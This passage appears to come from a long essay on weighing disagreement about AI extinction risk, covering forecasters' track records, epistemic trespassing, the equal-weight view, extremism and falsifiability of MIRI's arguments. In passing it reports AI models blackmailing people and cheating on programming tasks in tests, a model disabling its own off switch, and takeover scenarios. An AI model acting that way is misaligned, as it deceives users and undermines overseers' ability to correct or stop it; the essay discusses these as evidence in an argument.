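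Superforecasters also underestimated AI progress in other contests. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews an experiment that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters at the company Hypermind underestimated progress on AI tests the most. By the second year, machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low. Steinhardt's forecasts and those of the crowd on Metaculus, a forecasting website, were the most accurate.

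But the Metaculus crowd later made a large error despite its good record. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI model Claude. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the Metaculus forecast was still about 2035 just before the announcement, and had been in the 2040s in July. He adds that many forecasters don't keep their numbers up to date, so they probably expected a proof somewhat earlier than their forecasts showed.

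Superforecasters have since changed their views too. When the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a 2025 question about AI's impact by 2040, superforecasters had raised their average by 0.39 points on its ten-point scale, and experts had raised theirs by 0.20. Superforecasters now expect AGI slightly earlier than experts do (2047 against 2050). So the poor forecasts of 2022 are a weak reason to discount superforecasters' current views on AI progress.

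### Why a record on capabilities may not carry over

The organisers also found no significant correlation between how accurately people had forecast on the 38 questions and how worried they were about existential risk. The questions also covered subjects such as hydrogen and nuclear weapons, so this doesn't rule out a link between accuracy about AI in particular and views on its dangers.

The tournament's 38 questions were too few to show much about who predicts rare disasters well. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* reports that the tournament's AI experts gave a 3% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, while superforecasters gave 0.38%. Suppose all 38 questions had been about unrelated disasters, and one forecaster had given each a 3% chance and another 0.38%. If none of the disasters happened, the first forecaster would have given that outcome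 a 31% chance and the second 87%. The result would favour the second forecaster by less than three to one, even though their estimates for each disaster differ eightfold.

The superforecasters' low estimate of extinction also doesn't depend much on whether powerful AI arrives. Suppose a forecaster gives powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, as the sceptics in the collaboration did, and gives extinction a 0.38% chance. If only powerful AI could cause extinction, becoming certain that it will arrive would raise the forecaster's estimate only to about 0.42% (0.38% divided by 0.9). An earlier arrival might raise it further, because people would have less time to prepare, but the olympiad result doesn't show by how much.

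People who worry about AI have predicted its test scores better than its effects. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses predictions by 421 people. Three quarters of them saw more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every human task would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. Their median forecast for the best AI score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual best was 40.7%. They were also nearly right about a test of machine learning research, but they underestimated AI's score on cybersecurity exercises by 20 percentage points.

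The same people underestimated some of AI's wider effects and overestimated others. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the real figure was $30.4 billion. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to "high", which it did. But they expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did.

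Participants who expected AI to surpass people at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected this later. One reason could be that people with long timelines don't always expect slow progress on tests. Ege Erdil of Mechanize, for example, puts less weight on test scores as a sign that AI can do real work. If two people both expect scores to rise quickly, a correct forecast of the scores can't show which one is right about when AI will surpass people.

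A good score can also reflect how a question is worded rather than good judgment. In 2025 the institute asked its panel when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematical problems with a $1 million reward each. In the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster Dan Mayland explains that he gave only a 2% chance for 2027 because the body awarding the prizes waits at least two years after a solution is published. The panel's experts gave 10%, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025).

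AI then solved two of the problems within 15 months. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 and the Riemann proof in November. Neither can complete the two-year wait before the end of 2027, so Mayland's 2% will almost certainly score better than the experts' 10%. But anyone who took his 2% as a forecast of what AI could do by then would have been badly misled. His 40% for 2030, about twice the panel's median, is better evidence of his view of AI. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) notes more generally that tournaments need precise questions with clear answers, which real decisions seldom provide.

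Past predictions are even less help in judging claims about regulation. The tournament's resolved questions were about AI tests, weapons and climate technology, so a good score on them doesn't show that someone can predict what a law will do. A law's effects depend on how companies, courts and voters behave, and the worried forecasters in Epoch AI's survey overestimated the public's concern threefold. People could build a more relevant record by predicting, before a reporting law takes effect, how many incidents companies will report under it. But even a correct prediction wouldn't show how many incidents there would have been without the law. Accurate predictions also can't settle how much delay to useful medicines is worth accepting in return for more safety.

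### Who is an expert on AI risk?

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne defines an expert as someone with enough evidence to answer a field's questions reliably or responsibly, and enough skill to interpret that evidence well. In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), he uses the title phrase for people who are competent in one field passing judgment in another where they are not. His first example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for his campaign against nuclear weapons, and later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. When medical researchers found that they couldn't, Pauling accused them of fraud.

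Ballantyne calls questions that need evidence or skills from several fields "hybridized". Whether AI will cause human extinction is one of them. People who build AI know how training works and what unreleased models can do. Safety researchers have studied how models behave when someone tries to correct them. Forecasters know how often dramatic predictions fail, and historians of technology know how long earlier inventions took to spread. A good answer would also need experts on governments, war and disease. Almost nobody knows all of this, so by Ballantyne's standard almost everyone who gives a confident estimate is trespassing, whether the estimate is 0.1% or 90%.

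Ballantyne considers three defences a trespasser might offer, one of which is that the other field has nothing relevant to contribute. He dismisses astrologers for this reason, although they have skills he lacks, and some sceptics treat research on superintelligence similarly. The sceptics could be right, but outsiders can easily call a field worthless without knowing that it is. Many philosophers have told Ballantyne that a central problem in his own speciality was a complete waste of time.

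In the Noahpinion post *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, the economist Noah Smith asks who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. In the AI debate, each camp can draw those boundaries to exclude the other. Most sceptics would have no standing to judge extinction risk if that required having published on AI alignment, and many of the best-known people who warn about AI would have none if it required having built successful AI systems.

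A trespasser could also claim to have evidence that settles the question, but Ballantyne replies that they must then explain why informed people still disagree. The Mechanize founders compare training with evolution, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers get only one try, but people who know both arguments still disagree.

The most common defence is probably that skills carry over from one field to another, which sometimes happens. In a 1941 repeat of a 1908 experiment, boys fired a BB gun at an underwater target. Some of them had first heard an explanation of how water bends light. When the experimenters changed the target's depth, those boys needed fewer shots to hit it than the others, because the principle they had learned still applied.

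Superforecasters make a similar claim when they turn from predicting elections and wars to predicting AI, and the tournament partly supports them. They were as accurate as the experts overall but less accurate about AI test results. Machine learning researchers also rely on skills from another field when they predict how governments will respond to AI, and nobody has tested those skills as thoroughly.

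Ballantyne recommends that people either learn the other field or hold confident views only on the parts they know. For example, an engineer could say that an AI trained in a certain way would resist being switched off, and leave others to judge whether a government would notice in time. Levy and Varley are more permissive in *Mind the guardrails*, arguing that outsiders have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers recognise, but must also know whom to defer to and take those people's opinions very seriously.

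A person's profession seems to make little difference to their forecasts of AI's progress. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) found no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy specialists. Forecasts varied much more between individuals. A quarter of the panel's experts gave at least a 50% chance that AI would help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less.

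### Who chooses to study AI safety?

Safety researchers have spent the most time on the arguments about extinction, and they are also among the most worried. Field suggests that knowledge of the subject explains much of this, but it could instead be that worried people are more likely to go into safety research.

Imagine 1,000 machine learning researchers, of whom 100 are worried about extinction. Half of the worried ones move into the new field of safety research, along with 1% of the others. The field then has 59 members, and 50 of them (85%) are worried, compared with 10% of the original group, even though nobody has learned anything or changed their mind. If people who stop worrying later leave for other work, the percentage will rise further.

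Selection affects the other groups too. People who think advanced AI will probably kill everyone are less likely to take a job building it, and some employees who come to believe this resign, so the staff who remain may be calmer than the evidence warrants. Superforecasters earned the title by doing well on questions that were mostly settled within a year or so, and this selection may favour people who expect the world to change slowly.

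Researchers would have to record people's views before they studied the subject, and ideally choose at random who studied it, to separate learning from selection. The 2023 collaboration comes closest to this design. Its sceptics hardly changed their estimates, so study alone doesn't seem to produce the level of worry common in the field. But the organisers had chosen them for their doubts, and people without a settled view might have responded differently.

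None of this makes safety researchers wrong. Cancer specialists also choose their field because they think cancer is important, and death counts confirm that it is. Nobody can confirm the risk of extinction that way, but people can check safety researchers' experiments. If a researcher shows that a model disables its own off switch in a test, others can repeat the test, whatever the researcher's motives.

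### When equals disagree

After allowing for all this, a reader may still conclude that two people who disagree are equally well placed to judge the question. Philosophers have argued about what the two should then do. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) defends the "equal weight view", under which each should think the other just as likely to be right.

Elga asks us to imagine two friends who consider each other equally good at judging horse races. After a close finish, one is confident that Horse A won and the other that Horse B did. If the first friend could reasonably stay 70% sure of being right, the same would apply to every later disagreement. After a hundred disagreements, this friend would expect to have been right about 70 times and would conclude that the other was the worse judge, even though neither had seen any official results. Elga calls this absurd. People who disagree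 about AI could make the same mistake by treating each disagreement as further evidence of the other camp's poor judgment.

The philosopher David Christensen, who holds a similar view, gives an example in which people shouldn't split the difference. Two friends divide the bill for a modest dinner, and one calculates a share of $28 while the other gets $280. The first friend can reasonably trust the smaller figure, because it was clear beforehand that an absurd answer would probably be a mistake. But Elga adds that the first friend can lose this advantage if the other finds $28 equally absurd and each has been right in about half of their past disputes of this kind.

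Many sceptics react to predictions of extinction as the first friend does to $280. Pinker calls most such scenarios preposterous, while Yudkowsky finds it just as absurd to expect people to survive superintelligence. Their reactions are no reason to side with either of them unless one has a better record of detecting real absurdities. Recent results suggest that people should trust their sense of absurdity about AI's abilities less than they used to, and nobody has a record of judging predictions of extinction.

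Thomas Kelly, who wrote *Bias*, objects that the equal weight view leaves out the original evidence. In work from 2005 that Elga quotes, Kelly argues that when two people draw different conclusions from the same evidence, the more reasonable one will typically be whoever judged it correctly. He later gave more weight to the disagreement itself, but still held that the original evidence counts alongside it. Suppose the evidence supports a 20% chance of disaster, and one person correctly says 20% while another misreads it and says 80%. If both move to 50%, the first person has moved away from the right answer only because the other made a mistake.

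Kelly is surely right that this is a loss. But the careful person can't tell from their own perspective who made the mistake, since both people think they have read the evidence correctly. Kelly explains what makes one of them more reasonable, but not how either could find out which one it is.

"Equal weight" also doesn't determine what number people should adopt. At the end of the 2023 collaboration, the median estimates of existential catastrophe were 0.12% and 20%. Their ordinary average is about 10%. Averaging on a scale of odds, where going from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 is a bigger step than going from 10% to 20%, gives about 1.7%. Either could count as meeting halfway, though the first is about six times the second. Elga says his view doesn't in general require simple averaging.

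### When camps disagree about almost everything

To decide whether an opponent is as reliable as they are, people need to judge the opponent without relying on the belief in dispute. Christensen requires this independence, and Elga builds it into his view by asking how likely people would think each side was to be right if they set aside their own reasoning about the question.

This works well for a restaurant bill, because a friend's other sums show how good the friend is at arithmetic. It works much less well when two people also disagree about most related questions. Elga imagines Ann and Beth, who are at opposite ends of the political spectrum and disagree about abortion. Ann admires Beth's intelligence and education. But when Ann sets abortion aside and considers Beth's views on related moral questions, she thinks Beth is wrong about most of those too, so she doesn't regard her as an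 equal. If Ann set those questions aside too, she might have too little left to form any opinion of Beth's moral judgment.

Yudkowsky and Barnett are in a similar position. They disagree about extinction, whether training produces predictable AI, and whether engineers will have time to correct their mistakes. If Yudkowsky sets aside extinction and judges Barnett by the other disputes, Barnett will still seem unreliable, and Barnett can reach the same verdict about Yudkowsky. Elga uses this feature of messy disputes to explain why his view doesn't require everyone to give up their convictions. But it also allows both camps to ignore each other, and the more they disagree, the easier that becomes. The disputes may also come from a single difference in assumptions, in which case each man is counting one disagreement several times.

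Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* explains that the philosopher Jonathan Matheson, by contrast, recognises that people in everyday disputes often can't tell who is better placed to judge, and accepts the sceptical conclusion that follows from giving each side equal weight. Applied to AI, this would mean that neither Yudkowsky nor Barnett should be confident about extinction, though each could keep investigating it and arguing for his view.

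People can more easily judge each other's reliability independently of a dispute when they still agree on some other facts. The tournament's superforecasters and AI experts accepted the same answers to the resolved questions and were about equally accurate on them. This gives them some reason, apart from their views on extinction, to treat each other as equals, although accuracy about hydrogen prices is weak evidence of good judgment about extinction. If they gave equal weight to their estimates of 3% and 0.38%, they would arrive at between 1.1% and 1.7%, depending on how they took the average.

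## How should arguments from groups regarded as extreme be weighed?

Readers have to decide whose views to count before they can give different views equal weight. Many people leave out groups they regard as extreme. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, calls the book "an extreme proposal to effectively outlaw promising AI progress". Critics of the accelerationists say much the same about people who want almost no rules. "Extreme" can describe what a group wants, how it acts or how its members think, but none of these directly shows whether its arguments are sound.

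### Positions, methods and mindsets

The philosopher Quassim Cassam separates these three meanings in *Extremism* (2021). People have an extreme position if it lies at one end of a political spectrum. They use extreme methods if they pursue their aims through violence. They have an extremist mindset if they are preoccupied with persecution and purity, hate compromise, and habitually see conspiracies, catastrophes or a coming utopia. One kind of extremism does not require the others. An absolute pacifist, for example, has an extreme position but rejects extreme methods.

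| Group | What it wants | How it pursues this |
|---|---|---|
| Stop AI | A permanent ban on superintelligence | Protests, including illegal blockades of OpenAI's offices |
| PauseAI | A treaty that pauses the most advanced AI until developers can show it is safe | Lawful protests and lobbying |
| MIRI | A worldwide shutdown of the most advanced AI development | Books, interviews and briefings for policymakers |
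| Accelerationists | Faster development with few restrictions | Building AI, lobbying and election spending |

None of these groups advocates violence by its members. Stop AI breaks the law but says it is committed to nonviolence. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an alleged threat from a former member of Stop AI, which said it had warned the police about him. Yudkowsky wrote in Time in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He was describing how states might enforce a treaty, so the proposal is part of MIRI's position more than its methods. It is still extreme, because such a strike could start a war.

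Mindset is harder to judge. Predicting a catastrophe can't count as evidence of an extreme mindset, since the dispute is about whether the prediction is right. Hostility to compromise is a better sign. MIRI wrote in its 2024 communications strategy that it feared lawmakers would weaken its proposals into "ineffective compromises". But it also asked governments and companies to prepare an "off-switch", a milder measure that would let them halt AI development if they later decided to. It added that never building smarter-than-human AI would be tragic. People who cared mainly about purity would be unlikely to take either position.

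Marc Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) shows some of the same signs on the accelerationist side. It calls deaths that a delayed AI could have prevented "a form of murder". Its section on "enemies" includes existential risk and tech ethics, though it says the enemies are bad ideas and not bad people.

A group's use of extreme methods is a reason to oppose its actions, but not a reason to think that AI is safe or that regulation is harmless. Similarly, a protester who goes to prison has shown that they are sincere, but they could still be wrong.

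### Extreme compared with what?

A position is extreme only relative to what other people think, and that changes. In March 2023, when thousands of people signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI, many commentators thought the idea outlandish. By autumn 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies wanted to slow down. The comparison also depends on whose opinions one uses. In a 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, 64% of American adults said that superhuman AI should never be built, or not until it is proven safe. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. The institute chose the questions, but on these figures accelerationists are much further from American public opinion than PauseAI is.

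Being in the middle doesn't make a position more likely to be true. If one person says a train leaves from platform 1 and another says platform 9, that is no reason to wait at platform 5. MIRI says it wants to "shatter" the Overton window, the range of policies that people regard as respectable. If being near the middle made a policy wiser, MIRI could make a pause wiser just by demanding a shutdown, although nothing about AI would have changed. Accelerationists could do the same in the other direction.

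People sometimes defend extreme positions by pointing to the campaigners against slavery, or to Martin Luther King, who in 1963 accepted being called an extremist and asked what kind of extremists people would be. These examples show that an extreme position can be right, but not how often, because people remember the extremists who won the argument and forget most of the others.

Disagreeing with informed people is better evidence of a mistake than disagreeing with the public. But AI researchers are divided about the risk of extinction. Their median estimate is 5%, which is far below Yudkowsky's near-certainty of disaster and far above the near-zero estimates of some people who call him extreme.

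### Reasons to discount extreme groups

In *The Crippled Epistemology of Extremism* (2002), the political theorist Russell Hardin gave an influential reason to distrust arguments from groups regarded as extreme. People learn most of what they know from others. Someone whose friends all belong to one closed group will hear many arguments for its beliefs and few against. They may reason quite well from what they have heard and still believe something absurd. Moderate members also tend to leave, which removes the people most likely to object.

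Readers can partly check how closed a group is, and the one around MIRI does hear objections. When MIRI's strategy appeared on LessWrong, Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize, replied that MIRI's arguments were weak and that shutting down the field because of them seemed premature. Another critic complained that Yudkowsky had expected a small team to write a self-improving AI and had mocked the approach that led to today's models. Many readers argued with the critics, and one publicly thanked Barnett for his patience.

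But people can hear objections and still ignore them. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes groups that don't hear outsiders from groups that have learned to distrust them. Participants in the 2023 collaboration heard the other side for eight weeks and still cared much less about its experts than about their own. A start-up whose employees all want to automate the economy runs the same risk as a safety organisation whose employees all fear extinction. In either case, outsiders should treat the agreement of 50 colleagues as little more than one opinion. They have less reason to discount an argument they can check themselves.

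Failed predictions of catastrophe are another reason for doubt. Yudkowsky and Soares write that people have often played down catastrophic risks, such as leaded petrol and Chornobyl. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) replies that many predicted catastrophes never came, from Malthus's predictions about population to the Y2K computer bug, and that Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity "no later than 2010". Y2K is a weaker example, because programmers repaired a great deal of software before the date arrived. Yudkowsky's failed prediction is a good reason to distrust his confidence and his dates, but the reviewer adds that someone who repeatedly predicts doom can still be right.

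People who expect extinction can also reply that nobody would survive to record it. Anyone who checks past predictions of extinction will therefore find that they all failed, even if some of the dangers were very great.

The reply is correct, but survival is still some evidence. Suppose someone plays Russian roulette with a six-chamber gun that is equally likely to be empty or to hold one bullet, spins the cylinder before each shot, and survives 20 shots. The chance of surviving that many with a loaded gun is 2.6% (5/6 to the 20th power), so the player should conclude that the gun is probably empty, even though they could never have observed their own death. But they have learned only about that gun. Similarly, humanity's survival so far is good evidence that asteroids and volcanoes rarely kill everyone, but weaker evidence about a machine that nobody has built.

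Scott Alexander gave a more general reason for caution in his essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. He found Immanuel Velikovsky's unorthodox histories convincing, then found a rebuttal convincing too, and so on through several rounds. He concluded that if false arguments in a subject seem as convincing to him as true ones, he should ignore how convincing they seem and keep his original view.

Suppose a reader gives a surprising argument a 5% chance of being sound. The reader finds 90% of sound arguments convincing, but also 80% of the unsound ones that clever people write. Being convinced should then raise the estimate only to 5.6%, because the likelihood ratio is just 90/80, or about 1.1.

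This is good advice for people who can't judge the arguments about AI, but it doesn't lead them to dismiss AI risk. Readers who follow it keep the view they started with, so those who start from what AI researchers think will keep putting the chance of extinction at about 5%. They also have to apply it to arguments they like, since a reader who can't tell whether MIRI is right about AI training can't tell whether the Mechanize founders have refuted it either. Alexander himself later co-wrote *AI 2027*, so he evidently doesn't think the advice rules out taking a surprising argument about AI seriously.

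In *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018), the philosopher Jeremy Fantl argues that people can sometimes know that an argument's conclusion is false even though every step seems compelling and they can't find the flaw. Zeno's paradoxes, for example, seem to prove that nothing moves. Most people can't say what is wrong with them, but they still know that things move. Fantl adds that when people know little about a subject, their failure to find a flaw is weak evidence that there isn't one.

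Fantl's argument applies only to people who already know that the conclusion is false. People can reject an argument that motion is impossible because they have seen things move, but nobody has seen a superintelligence leave people alone. So a reader may doubt MIRI's argument without being able to refute it, but can't use Fantl's argument to claim certainty that MIRI is wrong. The same limit applies to a MIRI supporter who can't answer the Mechanize founders but feels sure they are wrong.

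### How people at the political extremes respond to evidence

Extreme groups would deserve less trust if their members were unusually bad at changing their minds. Psychologists have disagreed for decades about whether rigid thinking is more common on the right, equally common on the left and right, or most common at both extremes. Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025) brought together supporters of all three views for *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right*. They listed 44 ways of measuring rigidity but unanimously accepted only one, which was how far people change a belief when they see evidence for it.

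In two studies with a total of 6,181 Americans, participants rated the accuracy of political statements from 0 to 100. Each person saw only one statement from a pair, for example either that the economy does better under Democratic presidents or that state economies do better under Republican governors. They then read supporting evidence, attributed to a source that left and right trusted about equally, and rated the statement again. For the second study, the researchers recruited extra people who called themselves very liberal or very conservative.

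Most participants moved towards the evidence, on average by about 19 points in the first study and 14 in the second. People further from the political centre moved only slightly less, by between 1.0 and 1.5 points for each standard deviation (a measure of how much people vary) of extremity in the combined data. Moderates were the least rigid, and on some measures the far right was slightly more rigid than the far left. The researchers doubt that differences this small have much practical importance.

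So someone's extreme political views are almost no help in predicting whether they will respond to evidence. The study is a limited guide to AI, though, because it measured distance from the centre on a left-right scale, which is a poor predictor of views on AI. The participants were also ordinary citizens in 2022, and Bowes and colleagues say that members of radical groups might differ. A larger change of view is also not always more reasonable, since someone who has read a lot about the economy has good reason to change their view less after reading one short blog post.

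### Multiplying the steps

Critics often object that extreme conclusions depend on too many steps. In the earlier example, five steps that were each 80% likely to be true had only a 33% chance of all being true, so an argument can sound convincing at every step and still probably be wrong.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog used this method in *Against "If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies"*. He gave a 90% chance that someone builds superintelligent agents, a 30% chance that ordinary training fails to make them safe, a 30% chance that better methods then fail too, a 40% chance that people would not shut the AI down after near misses, and an 80% chance that it could kill or disempower everyone. Multiplying these gives 2.6%.

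Laying the steps out like this lets readers change them one at a time. The Hugging Face attack was arguably a near miss, and companies went on developing more powerful AI afterwards. A reader who thinks this makes a later shutdown less likely might raise the 40% figure to 70%, which would make the result 4.5%.

One reply to the objection is that the steps may be correlated. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and each of five steps has a 95% chance of being true if it is hard and a 65% chance if it is easy. Each step still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance that all five are true is now 44%. This correction applies only if the original 80% ignored the other steps. If someone has already estimated each step on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, as Bentham's Bulldog did, simply multiplying the estimates is correct.

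Another reply is that several routes may lead to disaster. If three independent routes each had a 33% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is 70%. In practice the routes would overlap, since most require AI to become very capable. If each route still had a 33% chance, but all three shared one step with an 80% chance and were otherwise independent, the combined chance would be 64%.

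| Assumption (every step has an 80% chance) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| One route with five independent steps | 33% |
| One route with five correlated steps, as above | 44% |
| Three independent routes of five steps | 70% |
| Three routes that share one step | 64% |
| One route with ten independent steps | 11% |

The last row shows how easily someone can get a low estimate by splitting the same argument into more steps without raising the probability of each. People who want a high estimate can invent more routes. A critic who objects to the argument's length should therefore say which step is doubtful, and someone who says there are many routes should describe at least one other and estimate its probability separately.

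### Could anything prove them wrong?

Barnett also argued in his 2024 comment that if MIRI understands AI well enough to be confident of doom, it should be able to predict surprising things that will happen before doom. He and his co-founders later made this charge central to their essay, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They don't expect MIRI to produce a hostile superintelligence as evidence, but they call a theory that makes no testable predictions about earlier systems "functionally unfalsifiable". They compare MIRI to someone who suspects that a colleague's homemade cookies are part of a plot to poison the office. The colleague's good behaviour can't refute the suspicion, because a poisoner would behave well too.

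Yudkowsky and Soares had already given part of their answer on their book's website. In *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, they say that an AI that really wants to help and an AI with stranger motives would both behave well in ordinary situations. People have to look at unusual situations to tell the two apart, and there they find AI models blackmailing people in tests and cheating on programming tasks. In *Doesn’t the Claude chatbot show signs of being aligned?*, they add that Claude's resistance to attempts to make it harmful is weak evidence that it cares about harmlessness, because it might care about some rough substitute that would lead to very different behaviour if it became smarter.

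The Mechanize founders reply that blackmail and cheating are human vices, so this behaviour is evidence against the theory that AI has alien motives. In *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*, LessWrong user S.K. answers that the chatbot GPT-4o's obsession with spirals is hard to explain as a human vice. S.K. also points out that no current model has seriously tried to survive without people or take over the world, which is unsurprising because none could. Neither side seems to have said in advance which kinds of bad behaviour would count as human and which as alien, so each can explain most incidents with its own theory afterwards.

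Yudkowsky has also argued that it can be easier to predict where something will end than how it will get there. Commenters on MIRI's strategy gave the example of a chess program that will certainly beat a person, though nobody can predict its moves. Barnett replied that chess has clear rules and a winner, while nobody has shown that people and AI will be playing such a game. Another reader pointed out that an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the earth can also say where it will be next month. This objection is stronger because someone who knows why an outcome will happen can usually predict at least a few of the events leading to it.

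Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, defended MIRI by arguing that falsifiability is a relation between two theories. If MIRI and its critics expect the same events until it is almost too late, those events can't refute either side, and the critics' optimism is just as unfalsifiable. He thought readers should ask who tries hardest to make predictions that differ from their opponents'. By that standard, he rated MIRI above the average intellectual but below some other people who worry about AI.

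This problem can arise even when the two theories make different predictions. Suppose MIRI's theory gives a 90% chance of a year without a serious AI incident, and a rival theory gives 95%. A reader who starts at 50% for each theory should move to 49% for MIRI's after a quiet year, or to 67% after a year with a serious incident. So an incident can reasonably alarm people much more than a quiet year reassures them, but a quiet year should still reassure them a little. Ten quiet years in a row should lower the reader's probability for MIRI's theory from 50% to 37%. Anyone who becomes more worried after each incident but never less worried after quiet years is making a mistake.

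MIRI has said fairly little about what would reassure it. It wants people to build smarter-than-human AI "only once we know how to do so safely", so a well-tested theory of how to control such systems should change its mind. But it says the AI capabilities it fears most can't really be demonstrated, and that "by the time they can, it will be too late". If so, MIRI should say which weaker warning signs it expects first, and by when. PauseAI demands a pause that developers could end by showing that their systems are safe, though people would disagree about what counts as showing this. Stop AI wants a permanent ban, which leaves no obvious room for new evidence.

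The Mechanize founders imply that they would worry more if people often caught AI systems plotting to kill everyone, or if engineers could no longer fix faults by trial and error. They don't say how many failures would be enough. Andreessen's manifesto is harder to test than MIRI's book or the Mechanize essay, because it says that more technology can solve any material problem, including those that technology created. Someone who believed this could respond to any harm AI did by saying that the solution was more AI.

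### A procedure, and two trials

These points suggest an order in which to examine an argument from a group with a reputation for extremism:

1. Write the argument down as a list of steps that lead to a policy, and leave out who made it.
2. Mark anything you would have to take on the group's word. Discount that for the group's motives, isolation and past mistakes, and discount nothing else for those reasons.
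3. Estimate the chance of each step, assuming the earlier ones are true. Then look for other routes to the same outcome.
4. Ask what the group's opponents predicted that the group did not, and what has happened since.
5. Find the mildest policy that the steps would justify, and compare it with the policy the group wants.
6. Do the same with an argument for the opposite policy.

MIRI's argument for a worldwide halt has roughly four steps: developers will build AI far more capable than people, present methods will give it goals that nobody intended, it will be able to defeat humanity, and people will get no warning early enough to act on. In Lawfare, Kraus names the last three as the open questions, asking how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would win, and what will happen before the first superhuman AI.

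Little of this depends on trusting MIRI. *The Problem*, for example, argues for the first step by noting that digital minds would be faster than human ones and easier to redesign, and that evolution never adapted human brains for science. Anyone can judge that reasoning. But MIRI also claims that many people at other organisations privately agree with it, and readers who can't check that claim should give it little weight.

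A reader who gives each of the four steps an 80% chance will put the risk of catastrophe at 41%. At 50% per step the risk is 6%, and at 95% it is 81%. The Hugging Face attack does little to settle which estimate is right, since both MIRI and the Mechanize founders could expect something like it.

Even at a probability of 6%, the argument justifies the off-switch that MIRI asked for, because preparing to stop requires giving up far less than stopping. An immediate halt needs more support, since governments would have to be able to enforce it and it would have to be worth the medicines and other benefits that people would lose in the meantime. A reader who gave each step a 95% probability and thought a treaty would work should support a halt, even if few other people did.

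**Removing restrictions.** Andreessen argues that AI will save many lives, that restrictions will delay it, and that people can solve whatever problems it causes, so governments should leave developers alone. This argument doesn't depend much on trusting him either, so his investments in AI companies are no reason to reject it.

The claim that AI will save lives is plausible, but it is a forecast, so anyone who rejects MIRI's argument because it relies on forecasts should be equally strict here. Whether restrictions cause delay depends on the restriction. A duty to report serious incidents would hardly slow the search for new drugs, while a ban on training larger models might. The claim that people can solve the problems afterwards has held for cars and planes, because their accidents left people able to improve the next design, but it fails for any harm that leaves nobody able to respond.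 Andreessen's argument, like MIRI's, therefore depends on whether people will get a warning they can use.

The mildest policy these steps justify is repealing particular rules that delay demonstrated benefits. Rules that keep self-driving cars off the road would be candidates where evidence shows the cars are safer than human drivers. To support removing every restriction, a reader would also have to be very confident that AI won't cause serious, irreversible harm.
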